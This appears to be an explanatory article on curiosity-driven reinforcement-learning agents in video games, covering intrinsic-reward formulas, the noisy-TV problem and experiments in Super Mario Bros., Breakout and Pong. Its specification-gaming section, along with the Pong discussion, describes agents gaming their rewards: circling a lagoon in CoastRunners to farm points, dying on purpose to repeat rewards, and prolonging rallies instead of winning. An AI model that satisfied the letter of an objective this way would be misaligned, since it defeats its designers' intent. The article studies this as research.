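# Curiosity-driven agents in video games: when seeking novelty serves the game's objective and when it does not

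## What a curiosity-driven agent is rewarded for

A curiosity-driven agent is a program that learns how to act from a reward it computes for itself, which is high when the program encounters something it has rarely seen before or failed to predict. Jürgen Schmidhuber described programs of this kind in 1991, and researchers have since tried many of them on video games, including Super Mario Bros., Doom and dozens of Atari titles. Games are convenient because researchers can train a program on curiosity alone and then use the game's score to check how well it played. The program sometimes gets through whole levels, but it sometimes stays in one place in front of something random. Researchers use several formulas for curiosity, which reward different things.

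### Observations, actions and return

Curiosity-driven agents are trained with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a tutorial, describes how this works. At each step the agent receives an observation, which in a video game is usually the last few frames of the screen, and picks an action, such as a joystick direction. The game then advances, and the agent gets a new observation and a reward. An observation can hold less than the full state of the game. In the Atari platform game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the screen shows how many keys the player carries, but not which doors elsewhere are already open.

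The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, here a neural network. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, keeps the sum finite and determines how much distant rewards affect what the agent does now. A reward 350 steps away counts for about 3% of its full value at γ = 0.99 and about 70% at γ = 0.999.

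In some games, an agent must take hundreds of steps before it can earn any reward. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) used a nine-room map in VizDoom, a research version of the shooter Doom. The agent earned 1 for finding a vest and 0 for everything else, and the best route from the farthest room took about 350 steps. An agent that has never found the vest has only zeros to learn from, so no policy looks better than any other. Researchers call such rewards sparse, and sparse rewards are the practical reason for adding curiosity.

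### Purpose, score and intrinsic reward

The reward that the environment supplies, in these games usually the change in score, is the extrinsic reward. The reward that the agent computes from its own experience is the intrinsic reward. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) gives the usual way of combining them,

$$r_t = r^e_t + \beta\, r^i_t,$$

with β setting the weight of the intrinsic part. Used like this, the intrinsic reward is an exploration bonus. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the weight can also shrink as training goes on. Pure curiosity drops the extrinsic term altogether and leaves the score as a yardstick for the researcher.

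Extrinsic and intrinsic rewards are hard to tell apart in animals because, as *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) points out, every reward signal an animal gets arises inside the animal. They are easy to tell apart in a video game, where the game provides the extrinsic reward and the agent's own code computes the intrinsic one.

What the designer wants, what the score rewards, and what the intrinsic reward encourages can all differ. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) makes a related, general distinction between a designer who holds the preferences and an agent that maximises the reward. A designer may want the agent to win a race, but the score may reward something else, and the intrinsic reward may match neither.

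A mismatch between an agent's reward and its designer's objective can sometimes help, though. Singh and colleagues put a simulated agent on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. They measured its fitness as the number of steps on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They searched 3,240 reward functions for the one that produced the fittest agent. Every function that beat the best purely hunger-based reward also penalised thirst, and the best penalty was small, 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. Some other functions made relief from thirst too rewarding, so the agent was thirsty far less often but also less fit. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis make the general point that when an agent is limited in what it can achieve, its designer can gain by giving it goals that differ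 from the designer's own.

Curiosity is a helper goal of this kind. The designer rewards novelty in the hope that it leads a limited learner to the vest, the key or the next level. The thirst experiment suggests that this can fail when the agent gets very good at the helper goal and neglects the goal it was meant to serve.

### Counting visits

The oldest idea is to count. If $n(s)$ is the number of times the agent has been in state $s$, the bonus is

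$$r^i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}}.$$

A count-based curiosity bonus can reward an agent with $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$ for visiting state $s$, where $n(s)$ is the number of visits so far, including the current one. The reward is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists this form along with $1/n(s)$, which falls faster. In both, the reward per visit approaches zero, but the total grows without limit. After $n$ visits to a state, the total reward from the square-root version is roughly $2\sqrt{n}$.

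Counting works when there are few states. On a game screen almost every frame differs from all earlier ones by some pixel, so nearly every count would be 1 and everything would look new. Marc Bellemare and colleagues got round this in 2016 with pseudo-counts. They trained a density model, which assigns a probability to each screen, and looked at how much that probability rose after the model had seen the screen once more. Suppose the model behaved like a plain tally, with this screen making up $N$ of $n$ observations. Its probability would be $p = N/n$ before the extra look and $p' = (N+1)/(n+1)$ after it. Solving for $N$ gives

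$$N = \frac{p\,(1-p')}{p'-p},$$

and this number stands in for the visit count. It need not be whole. A screen the agent has never seen can have a positive pseudo-count if it resembles screens it has seen, which is the behaviour one wants.

### Predicting what comes next

The other main family rewards mistakes. A forward dynamics model is a network $f$ that takes the current observation $x_t$ and the action $a_t$ and predicts the next observation, or some features of it. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, use the reward

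$$r^i_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2,$$

where $\phi$ turns the next screen into a list of numbers, its features, and the expression measures the squared distance between the predicted list and the real one. The model keeps learning from the agent's experience. Familiar places become predictable and stop paying.

If $\phi$ leaves observations unchanged, the agent has to predict raw pixels, and its error can stay high for reasons that don't matter to it. Pathak and colleagues give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No model can predict where every leaf will be, so the pixel error stays high for as long as the agent looks, although the leaves make no difference to anything it does. Pixels are also hard to predict in general, and small irrelevant details can make up most of the error. When Burda and colleagues compared feature spaces on eight Atari games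 and Super Mario Bros., curiosity about raw pixels did badly in every game.

Pathak and colleagues want the features to represent whatever the agent controls, and whatever it cannot control but can be affected by, such as a car with another driver. They want the features to exclude the leaves, which fit neither category. To do this, they train a second network to predict which action the agent took between two successive screens, given the features of both. The features then have to include whatever helps predict the action, but they don't need to include the leaves, which don't help with the prediction.

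In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues list as a possible weakness that inverse-dynamics features may leave out important things the agent cannot immediately affect. For example, an enemy that walks a fixed path regardless of the player does not help with guessing which action the player took, yet it can kill the player.

Burda and colleagues also tried passing the screen through an untrained network with random weights. The resulting features represent nothing in particular, but they stay fixed. If features change during training, a prediction that was once correct can become wrong, and the agent is rewarded for a place that has not changed. They rate four options on stability, compactness, and whether they keep all the information that matters. The fourth is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress a screen and reconstruct it.

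| Feature space | Stable | Compact | Keeps what matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | yes | no | yes |
| Random features | yes | maybe | maybe |
| Inverse-dynamics features | no | yes | maybe |
| Variational autoencoder | no | yes | yes |

No row of the table has a yes in every column, so the choice of features has to be made by experiment. Random features performed surprisingly well on Atari games, perhaps because the screens are simple enough for a random network to preserve most of what is on them.

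### Random network distillation

Random network distillation, or RND, keeps the random network and gives up on predicting the future. Two networks receive the same screen $x$. The target network $f$ keeps its random starting weights for good. The predictor network $\hat f$ trains on the screens the agent has visited and learns to copy the target's output. The reward is the copying error:

$$r^i = \lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \rVert^2.$$

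The prediction does not use the agent's action. The target's output is arbitrary but fixed for each screen, and the predictor predicts it accurately only for screens similar to those it has trained on.

If the predictor learned to copy the target on every possible screen, nothing would count as new. Burda and colleagues tested for this in the RND paper with images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, then measured its error on fresh examples of that other digit. The error was higher when there were fewer training examples of that digit, so ordinary training had not taught the predictor to copy the target on every image.

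The random network distillation (RND) reward has no clear unit. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that the reward is an unnormalised distance rather than a visit statistic, and that how fast it fades with repeated visits depends on the details of training.

### Where prediction error comes from

All of this rests on reading prediction error as a sign of novelty. The RND paper sets out four reasons why a prediction may be wrong:

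- The predictor has seen too few similar examples.
- The thing to be predicted is random.
- The model is too weak for the task, or lacks information that the answer depends on.
- A good predictor is within the model's reach, but training has failed to find it.

Prediction error indicates that something is new only when it comes from a shortage of training examples. Error can also come from randomness in the target, a predictor that cannot represent the target, or poor optimisation, and these reward the agent for situations it may already know as well as it ever will. Random network distillation (RND) removes the first two of these other causes because its target is a fixed function, and the designer can choose one that the predictor is able to represent. Poor optimisation can still produce error in RND, while a forward dynamics model can have errors from all four causes.

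Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent receives a reward of 4 on its first visit to a new room and half as much on each later visit. Its total reward from the room stays below 8, however often it returns. The agent can also watch tosses of a fair coin. Its model scores heads as 1 and tails as 0 and predicts 0.5, the best prediction available. The prediction is off by 0.5 on every toss, so the agent receives the squared error of 0.25 as a reward each time, and this reward never shrinks. After 32 tosses, the agent has received 8 from the coin, more than it can ever receive from the room.

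Discounting does not solve the problem. At γ = 0.99, an endless run of tosses is worth 0.25 / (1 − 0.99) = 25, and it is still worth 25 after a million tosses. A steady supply of new rooms, each with a reward of 4, would be worth much more than the coin. The problem arises when the new rooms run out, or are so far away that the agent would give up more reward from tosses on the way than it would gain by reaching them.

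Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment, later implemented in real experiments, about an agent in front of a television showing static. RND copes with the coin because the predictor learns what both faces look like, and the reward then disappears. Static is harder because every frame is new to the predictor. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports that RND fails much as raw prediction error does when the noise is in the observation itself. A different remedy rewards learning progress, the improvement in the model's predictions, so the agent gets no reward for a coin the model cannot get better at predicting. Burda and colleagues objected in 2018 that such measures required a lot of computation at scale.

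Counting has a similar weakness. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with a display and an alarm that may ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice. It can inspect the machine to learn whether the alarm will ever ring, which leaves the display dark, or it can keep the display running and see random digits and colours. The agent knows the display's rule in advance, so it learns nothing by watching. Inspection is strictly more informative, since an agent that has inspected could generate the display's output for itself.

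Yet with a pseudo-count bonus over any horizon of 64 steps or more, every reward-maximising policy skips the inspection, because the display produces a wider spread of observations and the bonus rewards that spread. A reward for surprise (the negative logarithm of the predicted probability) leads to the same choice at every discount factor. A better learning algorithm would not help, because these results apply to the best possible policies. Viteri and colleagues built the environment to expose this fault, and the results do not show how many real games resemble it.

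### Game over

When the player loses, the game software normally sends an end-of-episode signal, and the learning algorithm counts all later reward as zero. The curiosity reward is a squared error, which is never negative, so each extra step alive adds to the agent's return. The agent therefore learns to survive whether or not it is finding anything new, which the designer may not have intended.

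In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues note that an agent can reach a high score in some games when its only reward is 1 for every step it is alive and 0 on death. One such game is Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A researcher who leaves the death signal in place when testing curiosity therefore cannot tell whether curiosity or the signal produced the good play. Burda and colleagues say that earlier experiments without extrinsic reward neglected this problem.

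In their own tests, Burda and colleagues remove the end-of-episode signal and use a non-episodic return, which continues past game over. An episodic agent values the moment of death at $r$ alone, while a non-episodic agent values it at $r + \gamma V(x_{\text{start}})$, where $V(x)$ is the return the agent expects from screen $x$ onwards. Death sends the non-episodic agent back to the opening screen, which it has seen many times and predicts well, so it earns little reward there. Burda and colleagues found that their agents avoided dying for this reason. The penalty therefore depends on the layout of the game, and if losing led somewhere new, the same reward would favour losing.

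The change also affects how much risk is worth taking. The RND paper gives the example of a player, Alice, who tries a tricky manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. To use invented numbers, suppose the manoeuvre works one time in five and leads to discoveries worth 60, while failure ends the game. Playing on safely is worth 15, and starting again is worth 5. With an episodic return, the attempt is worth 0.2 × 60 = 12, so the agent plays on safely. A non-episodic return also counts the value of starting again after a failure, which makes the attempt worth 12 + 0.8 × 5 = 16, so the agent tries it.

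Burda and colleagues treat the extrinsic return, which comes from the game's score, as episodic even where the intrinsic return is not. If the extrinsic return continued past game over, an agent could collect a reward near the start, die on purpose, and repeat this forever. Their agent estimates the two returns separately and adds them.

### Specification gaming

Dying on purpose to collect the same points again would be specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The best-known case in a video game comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The boat race CoastRunners awards points for hitting targets along the course, and a reinforcement-learning agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over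 the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

The agent in that account was not driven by curiosity. It maximised the score, whereas OpenAI wanted it to finish the race. Krakovna and colleagues add that whether such behaviour is a fault depends on the aim. The loophole can count as a success for someone testing a learning algorithm, because the algorithm found more reward, but not for someone who wants the race finished.

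The term "specification gaming" is awkward to apply to a purely curious agent, because nobody gave that agent the game's objective. If it tosses a coin forever and never finishes the level, it has failed as a player but may have fully satisfied its own reward. Whether it has gamed a specification depends on whose specification is meant. The term fits if the designer wanted the level finished and chose curiosity as a stand-in for that goal, because Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly enough to include auxiliary rewards. In that case, the error was the designer's choice of stand-in.

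If the designer wanted exploration for its own sake, the coin still counts as gaming the reward, since the agent collects the reward for novelty without finding anything new. But an agent that visits every room and scores nothing has done what the designer wanted. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues judge their agents by score but warn that it is only a proxy for exploration, because a game's points can be arbitrary and need not match what a curious agent explores.

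## Super Mario Bros.: advancing through levels without a score

Super Mario Bros. is one of the clearest cases in which seeking novelty serves a game's objective. In Nintendo's 1985 platform game, the player runs and jumps from left to right, past pits and enemies, until Mario reaches the end of the level and the game loads the next one. Several research groups have trained agents on it without any reward from the game, and some of those agents completed whole levels.

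### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module in Level 1-1

Pathak and colleagues generated the reward with what they call the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which combines the two networks described earlier. The inverse model predicts the action and so shapes the features. The forward model predicts the next features, and its error is the reward.

The two networks train together, with the inverse model's loss weighted four times as heavily as the forward model's. If the features were identical for every screen, the forward model would predict them perfectly and the curiosity reward would vanish. The inverse loss discourages such features because the inverse model could only guess at the action from them.

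Pathak and colleagues covered 40% of the agent's view in VizDoom with white noise to check that the features leave out what the agent cannot affect. The ICM agent still found the vest every time. An agent that predicted raw pixels solved the same task without the noise but did much worse with it.

In Mario, the agent saw small greyscale screens, chose among 14 button combinations and received only the curiosity reward. It learned to cross a little over 30% of Level 1-1. It also learned to kill and dodge enemies, although it got no direct reward for either.

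A pit 38% of the way through the level stopped the agent. Clearing it takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. An agent that chose uniformly at random among 14 actions would produce a given sequence of 15 about once in 10¹⁷ attempts. The real odds were better, since a trained agent doesn't press buttons at random and more than one sequence may work. But an agent that always falls in never sees the far side, so it never receives the reward that would teach it to jump. Pathak and colleagues regard this as a problem of policy learning, largely separate from the definition of curiosity.

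### Eleven levels

Burda and colleagues returned to Mario in their large-scale study. They used a faster simulator, about 100 times as much training and a different learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. Their agent passed several levels. They then increased the number of copies of the game running in parallel from 128 to 2,048, using random features for the curiosity reward. In this larger run, the agent discovered 11 of the game's 32 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

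Burda and colleagues' graph compares the two runs by gradient steps (updates to the network), not by frames played. Each copy of the game plays 128 steps between rounds of training, so 2,048 copies collect 262,144 steps per round, while 128 copies collect 16,384. At the same point on the graph, the larger run has used roughly 16 times as much play. The comparison shows that larger batches make each update more useful, but it doesn't show whether the agent learns more from each hour of play, and the researchers state that they make no claim about sample efficiency.

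Their result fits the view that the pit was a policy-learning problem, because a better-trained agent got past it with prediction error still as the reward. But they had also changed the features, the length of training and the treatment of game over, so the success can't be attributed to any single change.

A later experiment complicates the picture. Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *RLeXplore*, tested eight intrinsic rewards with PPO, using Level 1-1 with no reward from the game. Their version of ICM completed 2% of the level after 1 million steps and 30% after 10 million, about where Pathak's agent had stalled. A reward that Raileanu and Rocktäschel introduced in *RIDE* (2020) reached 100% in the same 10 million steps. It is

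$$r^i_t = \frac{\lVert \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t) \rVert}{\sqrt{N_{\text{ep}}(s_{t+1})}},$$

where $\phi$ again stands for a screen's features and $N_{\text{ep}}$ counts visits to a state within the current episode. This pays the agent for changing what is on the screen, and the denominator discourages it from going back and forth between the same two views.

Switching to PPO did not fix ICM's poor performance at that budget, but switching the reward did. The size of the gap is uncertain because one of the paper's tables gives RIDE 100% at 10 million steps and another gives 50%.

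The percentages are also approximate, since Yuan and colleagues compute them by dividing the agent's return by 3,000. The results also depended on implementation details, as random network distillation earned nothing in Mario until they rescaled the screens using a running mean and standard deviation.

### Why new scenery and progress coincide

In 2018, OpenAI described the 11-level run and called the intrinsic reward particularly well aligned with advancing through the levels. The game's design creates this alignment.

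At the start of training, the forward model predicts everything badly, so almost anything Mario does earns a reward. After many attempts, the model predicts the opening screens well, and they stop producing reward. The largest errors now occur at the right-hand edge of the territory Mario has reached, where the scrolling screen brings in pipes and enemies that the model has never seen and could not have learned to predict from the earlier part of the level. The policy therefore shifts towards running right. As the agent returns to the new stretch, the model learns to predict that too, and the place with the highest reward moves further along.

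An agent in Super Mario Bros. has few ways to find novelty other than moving right. *GAN-based Intrinsic Exploration For Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained an agent on the first level with a different novelty reward and found that it also learned to keep moving right. Moving up and down showed it nothing new and only helped it get over obstacles.

Death sends Mario back to familiar scenery, which gives the agent a reason to jump over an enemy. Reaching the end of a level instead loads a long stretch of unfamiliar scenery.

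Yuan and colleagues chose Mario as a test partly because good exploration there correlates strongly with doing well at the task. Success in Mario is therefore weak evidence that curiosity will work in games not chosen for that property. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) reports that agents cannot clear Game Boy games, which are considerably more complex than Atari games, with curiosity alone. It uses curiosity to search for interesting snippets of play.

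### Coins, time and the flag

A hand-written reward makes it easier to see what curiosity leaves out. *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (2026) gives its agents 100 for reaching the flagpole, −50 for dying, 0.5 for each step to the right and −0.1 for standing still. The fuller versions of its level add 1 for breaking a brick, 3 for hitting a question block and 5 for stomping on a Goomba, the game's basic walking enemy. Crossing the whole level earns about 49.5 in step rewards, an amount meant to guide the agent without making the flagpole irrelevant.

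The curiosity reward assigns no fixed value to any of these events. The agent gets a reward for touching a coin only while its forward model mispredicts what happens. Dawdling has no direct penalty, though it delays the next new screen and the clock may run out. The flag's value to the agent depends only on what comes after it. If the game restarted Level 1-1 whenever the agent finished it, an agent whose return continued across the restart would have no more reason to touch the flag than to fall down a pit, since both lead back to the same familiar screen.

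*marai agent* (michaelburge.us, 2019), an independent replication that trained on each level for up to 350 hours of play, found that curiosity encouraged moving right or finding bonus rooms, and that this was often enough to complete a level. The agent is rewarded for finding a bonus room because the scenery is new, whether or not the room brings Mario closer to the end of the level.

The main published results could hardly have detected indifference to coins. ALF, a software library, documents a Mario wrapper taken from the code of the large-scale study. The wrapper rewards each increase in Mario's horizontal position beyond his previous furthest point, which resets at each new level. An agent that ignores every coin loses nothing on this measure. The Mario curves therefore show that curiosity goes along with distance travelled, which is close to the game's stated objective but is not its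 score.

DI-engine's *gym super mario bros* documentation lists separate readings for coins, points, time left, horizontal position and whether Mario reached the flag, so it would be simple to check whether a curious agent is indifferent to coins and time. An indifferent agent would match a score-trained agent on position but fall behind on coins or time left. The RLeXplore percentages partly account for time, because an agent gets the full 3,000 only by finishing the level without wasting any.

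### From one level to the next

To test whether their agent had only memorised Level 1-1, Pathak and colleagues ran it on two other levels, first without further training and then after more training on curiosity alone. They compared it with agents trained on those levels from scratch. The table gives the mean distance Mario covered.

| Training | Level 2 (dark) | Level 3 (daylight) |
|---|---:|---:|
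| Level 1 policy, unchanged | 31.9 | 319.3 |
| Level 1 policy, 1.5 million more iterations | 466 | 97.5 |
| From scratch, 1.5 million iterations | 399.7 | 11.8 |
| From scratch, longer training | 455.5 (3.5 million) | 42.2 (5 million) |

The best evidence of a transferable skill comes from the daylight level, where the unchanged policy travelled more than seven times as far as an agent that had trained there for 5 million iterations. On the dark level it got almost nowhere until it had trained further. Pathak and colleagues conclude that early practice on Level 1 followed by this further training beat longer training from scratch, but the mean distances, 466 and 455.5, differ by less than their standard errors. The share of runs that got past a distance of 600 supports their conclusion better, at 42.6% with the early practice and 28.1% from scratch.

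Further training on the daylight level weakened the running and jumping skills that the agent had learned from curiosity, cutting its distance from 319.3 to 97.5. Pathak and colleagues compare the decline to boredom and attribute it to a hard point that the agent could not pass. Everything before that point had become predictable, so the reward fell almost to zero, and continued updates with so little reward gradually degraded the policy.

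Burda and colleagues repeated the transfer test from Level 1-1 with two kinds of features, random and inverse-dynamics. They describe Level 1-2 as sharing Level 1-1's blue daytime background and Level 1-3 as dark, the reverse of the earlier paper's labels, so it is best to match the two sets of results by colour rather than level number. On the daytime level, agents with either kind of features benefited from their earlier training. On the dark level, only the inverse-dynamics agents did, and they benefited less.

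Burda and colleagues point to the change of colour scheme to explain why the random features failed, even though they had been normalised to reduce differences between levels. This is probably because a random network responds to whatever brightness patterns its fixed weights pick up, so a new background alters its output even where the pipes and enemies behave as before. The forward model then has to learn unfamiliar features from the beginning. Inverse-dynamics features mainly capture whatever reveals Mario's action, which depends less on the background, and they keep adapting during training. Burda and colleagues tested only two pairs of levels and ask for a wider analysis.

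Yuan and colleagues instead chose a random level for each episode. RIDE and E3B, which both measure novelty within the current episode, were the best single rewards, and combining them worked best overall. This may be partly because novelty that resets each episode cannot run out permanently at a hard point.

Winning unseen levels is difficult whatever reward an agent is trained on. *Stack more levels* (2026) says it remains unclear whether any agent can reliably win them in real time without planning in a simulator. It also finds that the number of training levels strongly affects performance on new ones, so an agent that has practiced on only one level faces a severe test on others.

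### Cautious Curiosity

Zhou, Machado and Harteveld (2023), in *Cautious Curiosity*, asked whether a different curiosity formula would make an agent play more like a person. They drew on psychological research suggesting that people are most curious about things they partly understand, so that curiosity rises with the gap in their knowledge and then falls, in an inverted U. Their reward approximates the curve with two straight lines. If $P$ is the forward model's squared error, η a scaling constant and ψ a threshold, then

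$$r^i = \begin{cases} \eta P & \text{if } P < \psi,\\ -\eta P + 2\psi & \text{if } P > \psi. \end{cases}$$

With η = 1 and ψ = 10, errors of 4 and 16 both give the agent a reward of 4, and an error above 20 gives a negative reward. At each step, the formula adds the squared distance between the latest two screens' features to the threshold ψ. Since that distance is never negative, the threshold cannot fall, and the formula behaves more and more like ordinary ICM.

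Zhou and colleagues compared this agent with ICM, A3C without curiosity (the learning algorithm both agents use), a random agent and three average human players. They also trained the curious agents on a dense reward from the game, so we can learn little from the experiment about pure curiosity. One hundred people each watched 15 one-minute videos and rated how human the player seemed, from 0 to 10.

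| Player | Time used | Mistakes | Median rating, three videos |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Cautious Curiosity | 65 | 4 | 7, 7, 7 |
| ICM | 58.3 | 1 | 5, 6, 4.5 |
| A3C | 60 | 1.33 | 5, 6, 7 |
| Human | 96 | 3.67 | 7, 7, 7 |
| Random | 400 (limit) | not given | 3, 4, 3 |

The cautious agent tended to stay on the ground, where it met more Goombas, while the ICM agent often ran along the tops of the bricks. It also bumped into pipes and bricks more often, and raters frequently cited mistakes as their reason for thinking a player was human.

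The cautious agent's ratings did not differ significantly from those of the human players or A3C (p = 0.16 for both). The paper's claim that every other comparison was significant at the 0.01 level is inconsistent with its table. Raters found the cautious agent more human than ICM (p = 0.03), which is a clearer result, but the overall effect was weak. On Levels 1-2, 1-3 and 1-4, the cautious agent failed to avoid obstacles or enemies and died near the start.

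In 39 comments, some raters also took ignoring the game's content, such as coins and mushrooms, as a sign that the player was a machine. Nine of those comments were about videos of the human players.

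## Breakout and Pong: keeping the ball in play

In Breakout and Pong, the player slides a paddle to return a moving ball. In Breakout, every brick the ball hits disappears and adds points, so the score climbs for as long as the ball stays in play. In Pong, a player scores only when the opponent misses, so each return postpones the point. Burda and colleagues trained purely curious agents on both games in their large-scale study. The agents learned to return the ball in each, but while the Breakout score rose with the skill, the Pong score levelled off.

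### Breakout

The wall in Atari Breakout has 108 bricks, each either standing or gone, which allows 2¹⁰⁸ patterns, or about 3 × 10³². Most of them never come up in play, but an agent is unlikely to run out of new ones. Burda and colleagues use the changing wall to explain why the agent plays well. The more bricks the ball knocks out in succession, the more complicated the remaining pattern becomes and the more curiosity reward the agent can collect, so it scores points as a by-product.

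When the agent misses the ball, it loses a life but the wall stays as it was. When it loses its last life, the game restarts with the familiar full wall, so the agent has the same reason to keep the ball in play as it had to keep Mario alive.

OpenAI reports that the curiosity reward spikes when the agent sees a new configuration of bricks early in training, and again when it first clears the level, after several hours. The spike for clearing the level probably doesn't last. When the final brick breaks, the game puts up a new wall, a sudden change that the forward model hasn't yet learned to predict. Once the model has learned it, clearing the level leads to a familiar full wall, as game over does. Most of the lasting reward then comes from breaking bricks along the way.

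Burda and colleagues cite Breakout as an example of curious agents sometimes scoring about as well as agents trained on the score. *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports a Breakout score of 373.5 for an agent with a related reward. Clearing one full wall is worth 432 points. The agent's forward model predicts a range of possible next screens instead of a single one, and the agent gets a larger reward when the model gave the actual next screen a low probability.

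### A reward for staying alive

Rewarding an agent just for surviving can also produce a high Breakout score, and the end-of-episode signal can introduce such a reward without the researchers noticing. A high score alone therefore does not show that curiosity works.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, with a discount factor of 0.99. If the learning algorithm counts reward after game over as zero, playing forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, while losing the last life after ten more steps is worth about 9.6, so the agent has a strong reason to return the ball. Without the end-of-episode signal, the reward continues into the next game. Both futures are then worth 100, and the agent learns nothing from the constant reward.

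Part of the curiosity reward acts like a constant positive reward, which encourages the agent to stay alive. Burda and colleagues point out that negative rewards would have the opposite effect, and the agent would learn to end the game as quickly as possible. The sign of the reward therefore determines whether the agent learns to survive, which is most of what it needs to learn in Breakout.

Like Burda and colleagues, *Flow-based Intrinsic Curiosity Module* (2019) removed the end-of-episode signal when testing pure curiosity on Super Mario Bros. and five Atari games. Without that signal, the agent's only reason to prefer survival in Breakout is that a half-broken wall is less predictable than a full one.

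Other researchers have added a survival reward on purpose. *Learning Rules from Rewards* (2022) trained a different kind of agent on Pong, where the built-in opponent follows the ball closely (the correlation between the two was 0.84 over ten games of random play). An agent that starts by moving at random gets little useful feedback against such an opponent. To encourage long games, the researchers added 0.1 to the reward at each step, so ten steps of play were worth as much as one point.

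### Pong against the built-in opponent

Burda and colleagues found that when a curious agent played Pong against the built-in opponent, games grew longer while the score levelled off. They conclude that the agent maximises the number of bounces, not the score. OpenAI likewise describes an agent that learned to prolong the game instead of winning it. A hidden survival reward cannot explain this behaviour, because these agents trained without the end-of-episode signal.

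The rules of Pong support the inference from longer games to longer rallies. A game ends when one side has 21 points. If the other side has $k$, the two have contested $21 + k$ points and the winning margin is $21 - k$, so

$$\text{points contested} = 42 - \text{margin}.$$

Researchers plot the agent's points minus the opponent's. If the average of this margin stays the same and the same side usually wins, the number of points per game also stays the same. If games still get longer, each point must last longer on average.

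The levelling-off is harder to interpret, since an agent may stop improving its score because winning would reduce its curiosity reward or because it never learned the shots that beat the opponent. Against an opponent that tracks the ball well, a safe return usually continues the rally, and winning the point takes a more difficult shot. The two curves fit both explanations, but a simple calculation shows why even an agent that could win might prefer to rally.

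Take an illustrative case in which each step of a rally pays 0.1 in curiosity reward. After a point, the ball disappears and the game prepares for the next serve, and this pause lasts 20 predictable steps that pay 0.01 each. An agent that scores after every 50 rally steps earns on average

$$\frac{50 \times 0.1 + 20 \times 0.01}{70} = \frac{5.2}{70} \approx 0.074$$

per step. An agent that rallies forever earns 0.1. The preference does not depend on the lengths chosen, because any time spent in the pause lowers the average as long as the pause pays less than the rally. If each point lasted 200 steps, the average would be about 0.092, still below 0.1.

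Losing a point leads to the same pause, so the agent in this example avoids winning points exactly as much as it avoids losing them. A modest reward for scoring would not change its choice. Adding 1 for each point won raises the average to 6.2 / 70, or about 0.089, and scoring would become the better choice only if each point were worth more than 1.8.

Breakout has almost no conflict between scoring and keeping the ball in play. The player scores when the ball hits a brick, and the ball then bounces back, so the rally continues.

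### Curiosity on both sides

Burda and colleagues wanted to know how much their agents' behaviour in competitive games depended on an opponent that follows fixed rules, so they replaced Pong's built-in player with a second curiosity-driven paddle. The setup is closer to one agent controlling both paddles than to multi-agent curiosity, as they describe it. The two paddles share the early layers of one network, and the agent chooses a combined action for both. In the released code (*wrappers.py*), each side has six options, which makes 36 combinations, and the game's own reward is set to zero.

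When one agent controls both paddles in two-player Pong, the score cannot measure how well it plays. Each point gives 1 to the player who scores and −1 to the opponent, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation, so the agent's total is always zero. Burda and colleagues therefore plot the length of the game.

Game length is an imperfect measure of how long the agent keeps the ball in play, because a game also lasts longer if nobody serves. The Farama Foundation's version of Pong takes a point from a player who waits more than two seconds to serve, to prevent endless stalling. Burda and colleagues used a different software library, which may not have that rule. But stalling would earn little curiosity reward, because a still screen is easy to predict. OpenAI also describes the agent as keeping the ball in play.

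The rallies became so long that they broke the emulator, the program that imitates the Atari console. After a certain number of steps, it began cycling randomly through background colours and stopped responding to the agent's actions. The graph of game length jumps at this point, but the agent no longer controls the paddles, so the jump doesn't reflect a gain in skill. The graph plots only length, so it doesn't show whether the agent found the random colours rewarding.

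Bai and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2020 and saw the same breakdown when games reached about 10,000 steps, or around 11 minutes of play at four frames per step and 60 frames per second. Their agent reached that length with half as much training as an agent using Burda's random-features reward.

Bai and colleagues interpret the result as more competitive, with each side trying to beat the other while avoiding the dead ball that ends the episode. They also claim that the players reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Long games are weak evidence for this, because cooperating paddles would also produce them, and the experiment does not test whether either side could win more points by playing differently. Bai and colleagues define the return as a sum that stops when the episode ends. If they trained with that definition, the agents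 may have sustained long rallies partly for the survival reward that Burda and colleagues deliberately removed.

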